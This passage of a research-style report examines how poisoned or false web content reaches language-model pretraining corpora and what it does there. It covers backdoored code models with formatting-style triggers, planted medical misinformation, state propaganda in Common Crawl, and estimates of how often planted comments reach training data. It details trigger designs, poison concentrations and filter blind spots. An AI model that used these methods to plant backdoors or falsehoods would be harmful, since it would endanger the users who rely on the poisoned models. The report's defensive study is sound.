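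For text, the team rebuilt the public FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline filter sets. The table shows the share of documents each set would have kept.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
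| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

FineWeb and C4 kept a larger share of Poison Fountain than of the ordinary web, mostly because only 28.1% of the unfiltered web pages were in English. Among the web pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. FineWeb therefore kept a smaller share of Poison Fountain than of ordinary English pages, but not because of the errors in Poison Fountain. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. The same rule removed even more of the genuine documentation, because technical writing is full of numbers and symbols.

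Formatting mattered just as much for tarpits. The team built its own tarpit pages of meaningless text, and FineWeb would have kept between none and 91.9% of them, depending only on details such as punctuation, paragraph length and the number of symbols.

Trained quality classifiers did no better. The DCLM-baseline classifier, applied by itself, passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English web pages. The classifier used for Olmo 3 has the same weakness.

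Some of this output has already reached public archives. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that Reddit users had identified as running such tools. Nearly all came from tarpits, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The team also searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb's published corpus and found one page from Nepenthes.

The 93.6% figure for code applies only if someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to GitHub, because StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories, while Poison Fountain serves its code through websites. At least one other tool automates such uploads. Zhang and colleagues found that public filters rarely tell this faulty code from ordinary code, but they didn't train a model on any of the material, so their study doesn't show what the code would do to a model.

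### Insecure code only in chosen contexts

An attacker who wants to break into a particular kind of software has little use for random bugs and needs a backdoor whose payload is a known mistake.

Schuster and colleagues demonstrated an early version of this attack in 2021. According to Ghanem, a handful of crafted files in the training data made a code-completion model more likely to suggest insecure code, and the attacker could target a particular repository. One such suggestion was an outdated encryption method that leaves patterns in the data visible. Tran and colleagues write that this backdoor was easy to notice because it appeared whenever a programmer used an encryption function.

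TrojanPuzzle, which Aghakhani and colleagues published in 2024, made the poisoned files harder to find. It hid the insecure code in docstrings, which are explanatory notes that the computer does not run, so a search for known insecure code could miss it. Zhang and colleagues put 180 poisoned files from this attack, along with their clean originals, through the corpus filters. The shares of poisoned and clean files that passed differed by at most 3.3 percentage points.

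*Poison with Style* describes a backdoor trigger that the victim supplies without any help from the attacker. Many programmers use an automatic formatter, which rearranges spacing and line breaks to follow a fixed style. Tran and colleagues reviewed the most popular Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% enforce some style on contributions. The attack uses one of these styles as its trigger, so a programmer whose formatter applies that style sets off the backdoor just by asking the model to complete a function.

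The attacker in this design doesn't place anything in public code. They fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data and publish the result as a secure coding assistant. The work has two stages:

1. The model trains on about 100,000 real scripts in five common styles, because ordinary coding models pay little attention to formatting.
2. It trains on 13,638 to 32,706 further examples, depending on the weakness. Half pair the trigger style with an insecure function, and the other half pair unformatted code with a secure one.

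The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's code completions that contained the targeted weakness. The first three columns of figures come from real scripts that do the relevant kind of job, and the last comes from randomly chosen scripts.

| Weakness | Trigger style | No set style | Unpoisoned model | Random scripts, trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 46.8% |
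| Path traversal | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5–5.2% | 29.8% |
| OS command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3–1.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 3.0–4.2% | 1.0% |

The backdoor works well for most weaknesses but much less well for SQL injection. Adding instructions to write secure code barely changed the attack success rate. The comparison without the trigger used unformatted code, so these figures don't measure how often another tidy style would set off the same behaviour.

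The poisoned models were also worse at ordinary programming. According to the paper's abstract, they lost less than 5% on two standard tests, but the drops in its detailed results are larger. Scores fell from 85.4 to between 73.8 and 82.9 on HumanEval, and from 90.5 to between 80.7 and 84.4 on MBPP. A company that compared the published model with the original might notice the difference, but could easily blame it on clumsy fine-tuning.

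These numbers are little help in judging how easily someone could plant the same backdoor through GitHub. In a trial on a smaller model, the researchers mixed the data from both stages into a single training run. Poisoned examples made up roughly 8% to 12% of the mixture, yet the model wrote insecure code about as often as before. The attack worked when poisoned examples made up half of a separate final stage. For a trigger this subtle, thousands of poisoned examples were not enough without the right concentration or order, and an attacker who can only add files to public repositories controls neither.

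### What compilers, tests and scanners catch

The simplest check is whether the code is valid. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, will reject code with a missing bracket and often code that calls a function that does not exist. This check does little against Poison Fountain, because 99.7% of its code had valid syntax. Only 3.0% of its references to outside libraries failed to resolve, compared with 10.0% in The Stack. A developer who removed files for such errors would lose more genuine code than poison.

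Running the code against tests can expose broken logic. The program that saved blanks in place of values would fail any test that saved a value and read it back. But someone has to write that test, and a file copied from the web often comes without the rest of its project, including any tests. Tests also tend to cover ordinary use. The web shop's lookup passes every test with an ordinary name, and only a test that imitates an attacker would reveal the SQL injection vulnerability.

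Static analysis, which examines code without running it, is better suited to weaknesses of that kind, but how much it catches depends heavily on the tool. Tran and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if CodeQL flagged the code, so running CodeQL with the same settings would catch every insecure completion in their results. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, caught about 74% of the OS command injections and none of the code with improper input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. A scanner that looks for known security weaknesses is not designed to flag a wrong formula or an invented fact in a comment.

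A developer could ask another language model to review the code. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human checkers, and none matched the human judgements closely. The models came closest on invented functions and false facts, which a reader can check in one place, and missed more of the misused functions and broken logic. Most of the models were small or fairly old, so stronger ones may do better. Ghanem reports that autonomous systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities in a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

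Ghanem raises a further problem, which arises when the writer and the reviewer learned from similar code. Let b be the probability that the writer makes a mistake on a given task, and t the probability that the reviewer misses it. The share of tasks on which a mistake gets through is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E means the average over all tasks and Cov, the covariance, is positive when both tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The writer makes no mistakes on the easy tasks and errs on 40% of the hard ones, while the reviewer misses 20% of mistakes on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones. Multiplying the averages, 20% and 50%, suggests that mistakes will get through on 10% of tasks. The true figure is 16%, because the writer makes all its mistakes where the reviewer is weakest. Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that models used to write, defend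 and test software fail together in this way, though studies of pairs of models point in the same direction. A tool that works differently, such as a compiler or CodeQL, should share fewer of the model's blind spots.

Flaws that depend on context can pass all these checks if the tester never supplies that context. To look for a natural backdoor, the tester can rename variables, which leaves the code's behavior unchanged, and see whether the model's verdict changes. To look for a trigger like the one in *Poison with Style*, the tester can run the same scripts through several formatters, ask the model to complete each version, and scan the results. In the input validation case, the share of insecure code would rise from about 6% to 91% when the tester used the trigger style.

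## False statements on public websites

Developers can't check a statement by compiling it or running tests, as they can with suspicious code. How firmly a model learns a false statement depends largely on how much other text contradicts it.

### A technical term that nobody coined

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. When someone digitised them, the software read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. The phrase turned up again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

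The researchers gave language models snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still had the error. Based on what is known of each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the term most likely entered through Common Crawl.

Comparing model generations also helps date when the error entered the training data, as Witzenberger explained in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. The date is approximate because GPT-2 may have been trained on the phrase without memorising it. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more. The comparison also can't show whether the error came from the scans or the Iranian papers, since both existed before GPT-3.

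Almost no pages contradicted the phrase, because people don't write pages to explain that a technique nobody has heard of does not exist. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. Elsevier, which published one of them, at first defended the term, then issued a correction. Each new paper can enter the next crawl. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter that deleted every page with the phrase would also delete the articles explaining the mistake.

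### Medical falsehoods planted in an experiment

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information. They worked with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile touched on these topics.

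The team had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered collections gave more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical topics.

The researchers then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data to 0.001%, and more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, TechSpot reports. An unpoisoned model also makes medical mistakes, so the poisoning did not cause all of these errors. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team's senior researcher works, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

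False articles can be a tiny share of the whole collection but a much larger share of the text on their topic. If the 60 topics had equal shares of that 4.5%, each would account for 0.075% of The Pile. False articles making up 0.001% of the collection, all on one topic, would then be about 1.3% of the text on that topic.

The researchers estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They did not test this estimate, since they altered only copies of The Pile. It assumes that the amount of poison must grow in proportion to the training data, but Souly and colleagues found that this is not true of backdoors.

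The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. A likely reason is that such benchmarks spread their questions across the whole of medicine. Suppose 15 of a test's 1,000 questions concern a poisoned topic. If the model's accuracy on those 15 falls from 60% to 40%, its overall score drops by only 0.3 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions also include the correct answer among the options, unlike a patient's question.

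Neither rewording the prompts nor further instruction tuning repaired the models, so the team built a screen for their answers. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the diseases it treats. Software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the claimed relationship in the graph. NYU Langone reports that the screen had a sensitivity of 91.9% in a simulation, meaning it caught about 92 of every 100 harmful items. Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, and a screen of this kind could flag a correct finding that is too new for the graph. The screen works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, but it doesn't remove the falsehood from the model's weights.

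Alber and colleagues also acknowledge "incidental" poisoning, their term for medical misinformation that was already online. This report classes it as accidental error. Even PubMed, the main index of medical research, includes papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned, though those papers may have been right when they were published.

### Propaganda in web archives

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that publish huge numbers of articles, partly with AI tools. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* how much of this material had reached the Common Crawl web archive. The lab counted 37 articles from the network's English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site itself grew much faster than its archived share.

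DFRLab believes the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. To test whether propaganda in the archive ends up in a model, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the rest. A base model suits this test because a chat model's later training can hide what it has memorised.

The researchers could not test the Pravda articles this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the articles are newer. They turned to older material:

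- The Russian state broadcaster RT published an article in January 2023 promoting a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
- Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, ran a site called Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages from 2023, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them.
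- Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, had pages in the archive with no article text in them, because Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the JavaScript that loads it. The model did reproduce a press release that the network had circulated in a simpler format.

The Doppelgänger result shows that a model does not necessarily memorise pages that are in the archive. Meta removes duplicates and filters its data before training, so it may have discarded those pages. Alternatively, the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models usually need to see text many times before they can recall it exactly.

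DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result partly supports this, because the model had evidently learned the article. But a model that can complete an article from its first sentence may still call the story false when a user asks about it, and the test did not include such questions. DFRLab also expects the 40,000 Pravda pages to "almost certainly" skew future models, citing the finding about 250 poisoned documents. That finding was about a backdoor, whereas a propaganda article about Ukraine competes with other writing about the war.

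Counts of pages from the Pravda network depend heavily on which sites are included. For *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 domains associated with the network and found nearly 2 million non-English documents from 2024 alone. But the count starts in 2013, a decade before the network's English-language site began to build up, and Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of the documents as hard propaganda. Ukrainian and Slovak documents made up two thirds of the total. The figures may be inflated because "pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with the word in their names.

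Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered collection of training data from the chip company NVIDIA. The listed sites accounted for 30 documents per million in its high-quality portion and 2 per million in its low-quality portion. News articles tend to be well written whether or not they are true, and quality filters favor good writing.

### Training a model on state media

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examined whether news that governments publish for human readers also affects language models. The study began with CulturaX, a public collection of multilingual web text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared distinctive wording with material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions,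 the share reached 24%.

The researchers then gave Llama-2-13b, a model with 13 billion weights, additional pretraining on three kinds of text, each in a separate experiment:

1. news articles that the Chinese state had scripted,
2. other articles from state-controlled outlets,
3. ordinary web text from CulturaX, for comparison.

The researchers asked the retrained models about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared their answers with those of a Llama 2 model without the additional pretraining. If the extra text had made no difference, a retrained model would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese-language questions in about 80% of comparisons.

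According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a companion page to the paper, all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the strongest effect. Some of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese web text of any kind. One reason could be censorship, which removes criticism from the web before crawlers can collect it. Another could be the state media that CulturaX itself contains. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar scripts, such as Japanese.

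Extra training on state media alone gives a model more concentrated exposure to it than a commercial model would get from a mixed corpus. Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine human judges, who did not know which answer was which, rated the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also favoured governments more in the local language where the press was less free. The team calls this last result correlational, so the evidence about cause comes from the experiment with Llama 2.

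Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers suspect state media's influence on models is a by-product of how companies train them, with no direct effort at manipulation. The researchers worry that governments may now see a reason to write for models as well as for people.

### Telling learned falsehoods from retrieved ones

Three checks help to show whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or retrieved it:

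1. Find the earliest page that makes the claim and compare its date with the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. A claim newer than the cutoff can't have come from training.
2. Ask again in a new conversation with web search off.
3. If the developer has published a base model, give it the opening of the suspect page and see whether it produces the rest.

Each check can give a misleading result. A claim older than the cutoff could have reached the model through its training data or through a web search. With search off, a model may invent an answer or go along with a leading question, so the tester should also ask a similar question about something that no web page describes, such as a made-up contest in another town. If the model answers both questions with equal confidence, its first answer is poor evidence that it learned the claim in training. The base-model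 check detects only memorised wording, but a model can learn a claim from many differently worded pages without being able to recite any of them.

The third check also needs a comparison, because models can guess the end of a predictable sentence. *Memorization Evidence*, another companion page to the state-media study, describes a version that works on commercial models. The researchers took 1,000 distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general web text, gave each model the first half of every phrase, and counted how often its output closely matched the second half. The models in the original study completed 3–10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as that for general text.

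Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, writes on the site solomonmg that 2026 models complete far more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers tested the models. They let the newer models write answers up to four times as long, and counted a match anywhere in the answer. They also told the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

The hot-dog contest is easier to explain. Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist, published the invented ranking in February 2026. Google's AI answers and ChatGPT, though not Claude, repeated it within a day, which was too soon for training to be the cause. According to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security, some chatbots had noted that the page might be a joke, but they seemed to take it more seriously for a while after Germain added a line denying that it was satire. That change also indicates that the chatbots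 were drawing on the page itself.

Germain described a failed imitation in an interview with Pierre-Louis, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A Business Insider reporter published a rival ranking with herself in first place, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. Germain thinks this happened because other sites had by then repeated the original claim, including the BBC, whose article said it was false. New models could now learn the story from the same coverage. A model whose data runs past February 2026 might know it even with search turned off, so a tester who asks about hot dogs today should check the cutoff again.

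Most audits of chatbots do not separate the two routes. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the models. But according to the study's methodological appendix, each chatbot determined whether to search the web. The 5% figure is a fair measure of what users might have seen at the time, but not of how much propaganda was in the weights.

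### Subjects and languages with little other coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they did find to "data voids". *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) uses the term for subjects on which a search returns few results from legitimate sources. The hot-dog contest was an extreme case. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line, so a single page could dominate the topic.

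False pages make up a larger share of the training data on a subject when few accurate pages cover it. If someone publishes 50 false pages on a point about Plato that 50,000 accurate pages also cover, the false ones make up 0.1% of the pages on that point. If they concern a village council that has only ten accurate pages about it, they make up 83%. Lawfare describes how propagandists can fill such a gap in coverage by spreading a claim across many fringe sites until it looks widely reported.

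Even within a famous subject, some topics get little coverage, and one side can supply most of what is written about them without stating anything plainly false. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected English-language state media articles from public training corpora, 215,984 of them from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. They grouped the factual claims in the articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 of these contained claims from Russian outlets only. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia annexed it. A fact-checker looking for errors in single sentences might not flag "rejoined".

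Smaller languages are exposed across many subjects at once. Li and colleagues measured how much of the text in FineWeb and its multilingual companion came from state media, among which they counted independent public broadcasters. They did not judge whether any outlet was truthful.

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Share of those from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
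| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% |

Controlled outlets thus supply about one in ten of all Uyghur pages. Although the last column shows a high figure for English, controlled outlets' share of all English pages hardly changed, going from about 0.14% in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025. These shares come from multiplying state media's share of English pages (0.36% in 2013) by controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages (39% in 2013). The latter share has risen sharply in recent years, mainly because independent publishers began to refuse crawlers, which removed much of their text from the crawled data.

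Adding the other side's text helps only partly. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and supplied articles from state media through retrieval. When the articles came from the country whose language the question was in, the models' answers varied widely between languages. Pooling articles from all the claimant countries made the answers more consistent, but also led to the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better.

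A developer working in a small language also has less room to discard doubtful text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. Tilde had 397.4 billion tokens of English but only 9.8 billion of Latvian, so a thousand false pages would make up about 40 times as large a share of the Latvian text. To compensate for the shortage, Tilde repeated the Latvian data an average of 2.35 times, along with any falsehoods in it.

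To filter out propaganda, Tilde first removed sites on blacklists, including a blacklist from Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian material in the Russian text. The team then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Filtering by subject also deletes accurate Russian writing about the war, which leaves less of it to counter any propaganda the filter misses.

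## How much web content reaches a pretraining corpus

A false statement on a website affects training only if it ends up in the training data, and most web pages never do. DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl. If these passed FineWeb's filters at the same 33.2% rate as other English pages, about 13,000 would remain.

The inclusion probability is the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final training corpus. It is lower for text that an outsider adds to a page, such as a reader's comment, because many pages don't accept such text and a text extractor may discard it.

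### Three probabilities multiplied

Graf and colleagues call their method of estimating this chance HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(injectable) is the chance that a page accepts text from outsiders. P(captured) is the chance that the text is still there after a crawler saves the page and an extractor reduces it to plain text. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

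To estimate these for public comments, the team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found commenting software on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments on saved copies of such pages with poisoned questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the extractor and filters behind Dolma 3, the collection from which Ai2 drew Olmo 3's pretraining data. The last column of the table applies the results to 100,000 crawled pages.

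| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives crawling and extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of pages, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match the product of its own factors, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

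Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents). But Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished pool, while the figure for comments is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the pool.

The figures in Ettinger and colleagues allow a rough comparison with Wikipedia and Wikibooks on the same basis. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents, and 0.13% of that is about 340 million. Deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that had passed Ai2's first filters. If it removed the same share of these, about 85 million documents with a planted comment would remain, compared with 6.67 million from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Because comments are short, at about 50 tokens each, they would total only about 4 billion tokens, close to the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the pool. These estimates are upper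 limits because they assume that an attacker had posted on every page with comments in all 104 snapshots.

The first factor also assumes favorable conditions for the attacker. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03%. The team posted test comments only on its own copy of a website, to avoid harming real ones. The estimate therefore doesn't account for spam filters that aren't visible in a page's code, or for moderators who delete a comment before a crawler arrives.

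### What the crawler saves

All the pages in the HalfLife sample came from a crawl, so the 0.13% figure also excludes the chance that no crawler visits the page. Timing matters too, because a crawler that visits before the comment is posted saves the page without it. People exploit the same dependence on timing when they plan Wikipedia edits for just before a scheduled snapshot.

Content can fail to reach Common Crawl for many reasons. Zhang and colleagues found tarpit or poisoning output from three sites there, but none from five others they checked. Of those five, one blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text with a script, one returned only notices that the crawler had made too many requests, one served ordinary blog pages, and one had no record in the archive. Blocking has become common, with more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, choosing to block AI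 crawlers by July 2025, according to a count Zhang and colleagues cite.

The type of crawler also affects how much of a page is collected. A static crawler saves the HTML a server sends without running its scripts. A rendering crawler opens the page in a browser, runs the scripts, and saves the result. Common Crawl is static, so it stored the Glassbridge network's pages without their articles, which are loaded by scripts. Comments are usually part of the HTML, and both types of crawler saved them when Graf and colleagues tested this on their own site.

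Advertisements appear to be a worse route into a pretraining corpus than comments, even though advertising networks let outsiders place material on a very large number of pages without the owners' direct approval. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders for a script to fill in the reader's browser, and none of the slots contained a text advertisement.

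The researchers then visited 10,000 of the pages with a rendering crawler. This time most slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page, whose text browsers keep out of the surrounding document. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was only topic links generated by Google and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. P(captured) for these advertisements is therefore close to zero, however many pages carry them. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers place in the page themselves.

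It is unclear how well Common Crawl represents the private crawlers of large AI companies, because these companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store. A crawler that runs scripts would collect some text that Common Crawl misses, including articles like Glassbridge's. A crawler that revisits pages more often has more chances to collect a comment before a moderator removes it.

### What the extractor keeps

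An extractor separates a page's main text from its menus, footers and other boilerplate. Comments are a borderline case. Ai2's extractor, Resiliparse, applies simple rules about HTML tags and text patterns, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Its *HTML2Text* documentation lists a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content. FineWeb's extractor, Trafilatura, has a similar setting, which is on by default according to its *Core functions* documentation. A developer can therefore change the second factor considerably with a single option.

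The choice of extraction program also affects how much text gets through. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, reports that Resiliparse recovered 74.5% of the passages it should have kept, compared with 69.5% for Trafilatura. But Resiliparse also let in two to three times as much boilerplate as other leading programs. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in the tarpit Iocaine, whose typical page yielded no text with Trafilatura and 1,050 characters with Resiliparse.

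Extractors also affect which pages later pass the filters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three extractors and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version passed in more than one. A page that one developer discards may therefore end up in another's corpus, even if both use the same filters.

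The team recommends keeping every page that survives under any of the three extractors, which gave up to 71% more training text without lowering scores on standard tests. Doing so would also give a poisoned page three chances to enter the corpus.

More accurate extraction may let in more of what users write, whether true or false. *AICC* (2025) introduces an extractor that uses a language model. On forums and question-and-answer pages, where users' posts are the main content, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.58 for Trafilatura and 0.53 for Resiliparse, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the correct text.

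### What the filters remove

The HalfLife test took its heuristic filters, such as limits on length and repetition, from Ai2's own set. A page passes the English filters if a classifier gives it more than a 65% probability of being in English and it contains at least two very common English words. The quality filter compares a page's score with a cut-off that depends on the page's subject.

None of these rules is aimed at comments. Of the pages with planted comments, 11.6% passed both the heuristic and English filters, not far below the 15.4% of all web documents that passed the same stages in Ai2's processing. When the whole set of filters was applied, 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of the poisoned copies passed, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

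The filters rarely remove a bad comment because they pass or reject whole pages. Suppose a quality classifier averages a score over all the words on a page, which is roughly how the classifiers in this pipeline work. A 1,500-word article averages 0.80, and someone adds a 37-word comment that would score 0.10 by itself. The page now scores 0.78, so if the cut-off is 0.50, the comment enters the corpus along with the article.

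For the same reason, a well-written comment can't get a page through the filters if the page would fail without it. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false claims as comments and revise them over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. The revisions did not significantly improve the comments' chances of passing the filters.

Zhang and colleagues found that the filters passed poisoned and clean documents at similar rates, even when the poison made up much of a document. For TrojanPuzzle and two other published attacks, the pass rates of poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One attack used a rare word as its trigger, and a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a model to predict, removed slightly more of the poisoned examples. The public pipelines for web text that the team tested don't include such a filter.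 It would also be more likely to pass fluent false text, since text from Poison Fountain had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb's real web pages.

Deduplication removed none of the pages in the HalfLife test, probably because Graf and colleagues sampled a single crawl, while many of Ai2's duplicates were copies of the same page from different crawls. Since Ai2 kept the latest copy, a comment would survive deduplication if it was still there when the page was last crawled.

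Deduplication works best when a site repeats whole pages. One blogger's home-made tarpit served a small set of pages under many addresses, and Common Crawl's 179 captures of it contained only 55 different documents. The tarpit Nepenthes generates new text for each address, and 511 captures of it contained 495 different documents. The same comment under a thousand different articles would not make those articles near-copies of each other. Ai2 searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, which is more than twice the length of a typical comment in the test.

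The choice of pipeline can change the result far more than any of these details. The three public pipelines that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt kept from 0.2% to 15.3% of the same unfiltered web pages. Graf and colleagues tested only the Dolma 3 filters, so the 0.13% inclusion probability might be much too high or too low for another developer. If a multilingual project dropped the English filters, the probability would rise to about 0.33%, assuming the pages those filters had removed passed the quality filter as often as the others.

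Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, whose language filter had rated the meaningless page as English with 98.5% confidence. That page allows a rare check of their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters against the real corpus. The reconstruction kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages. Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in the two crawls the team searched, so about one would be expected to reach FineWeb. The match is encouraging for simulations of this kind, but one page in 36 would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1% or 10%.

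### Rewriting removes gibberish and keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of it in pages that had passed all the filters, using more than 250 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every page, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

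A trigger followed by random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger followed by an exact repetition of the preceding text survived in 1.0%. Both depend on wording that a paraphrase is meant to change. A claim that one company or product is better than a rival survived in 65.3%. The instructions called for a faithful paraphrase and did not include checking facts, so the paraphrasing often kept the false claim while improving its English.

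The fourth kind was a trigger followed by a harmful answer. The answer survived rewriting in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore usually separate the harmful answer from its trigger. A model trained on the rewritten documents would be less likely to learn the backdoor, but its training data would still contain the harmful text.

These rates would reduce the estimated inclusion probability for comments from 0.13% to about 0.09% for a false comparison and about 0.002% for gibberish. A developer whose rewriting model also checked claims might get a different result.

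### From inclusion to harm

To judge whether 0.13% is enough to be dangerous, Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues. Dividing 250 by the inclusion probability gives about 190,000 pages on which an attacker would have to try to comment. Only 3.4% of pages have comments, so most attempts would fail immediately, and about 6,300 comments would appear on a page.

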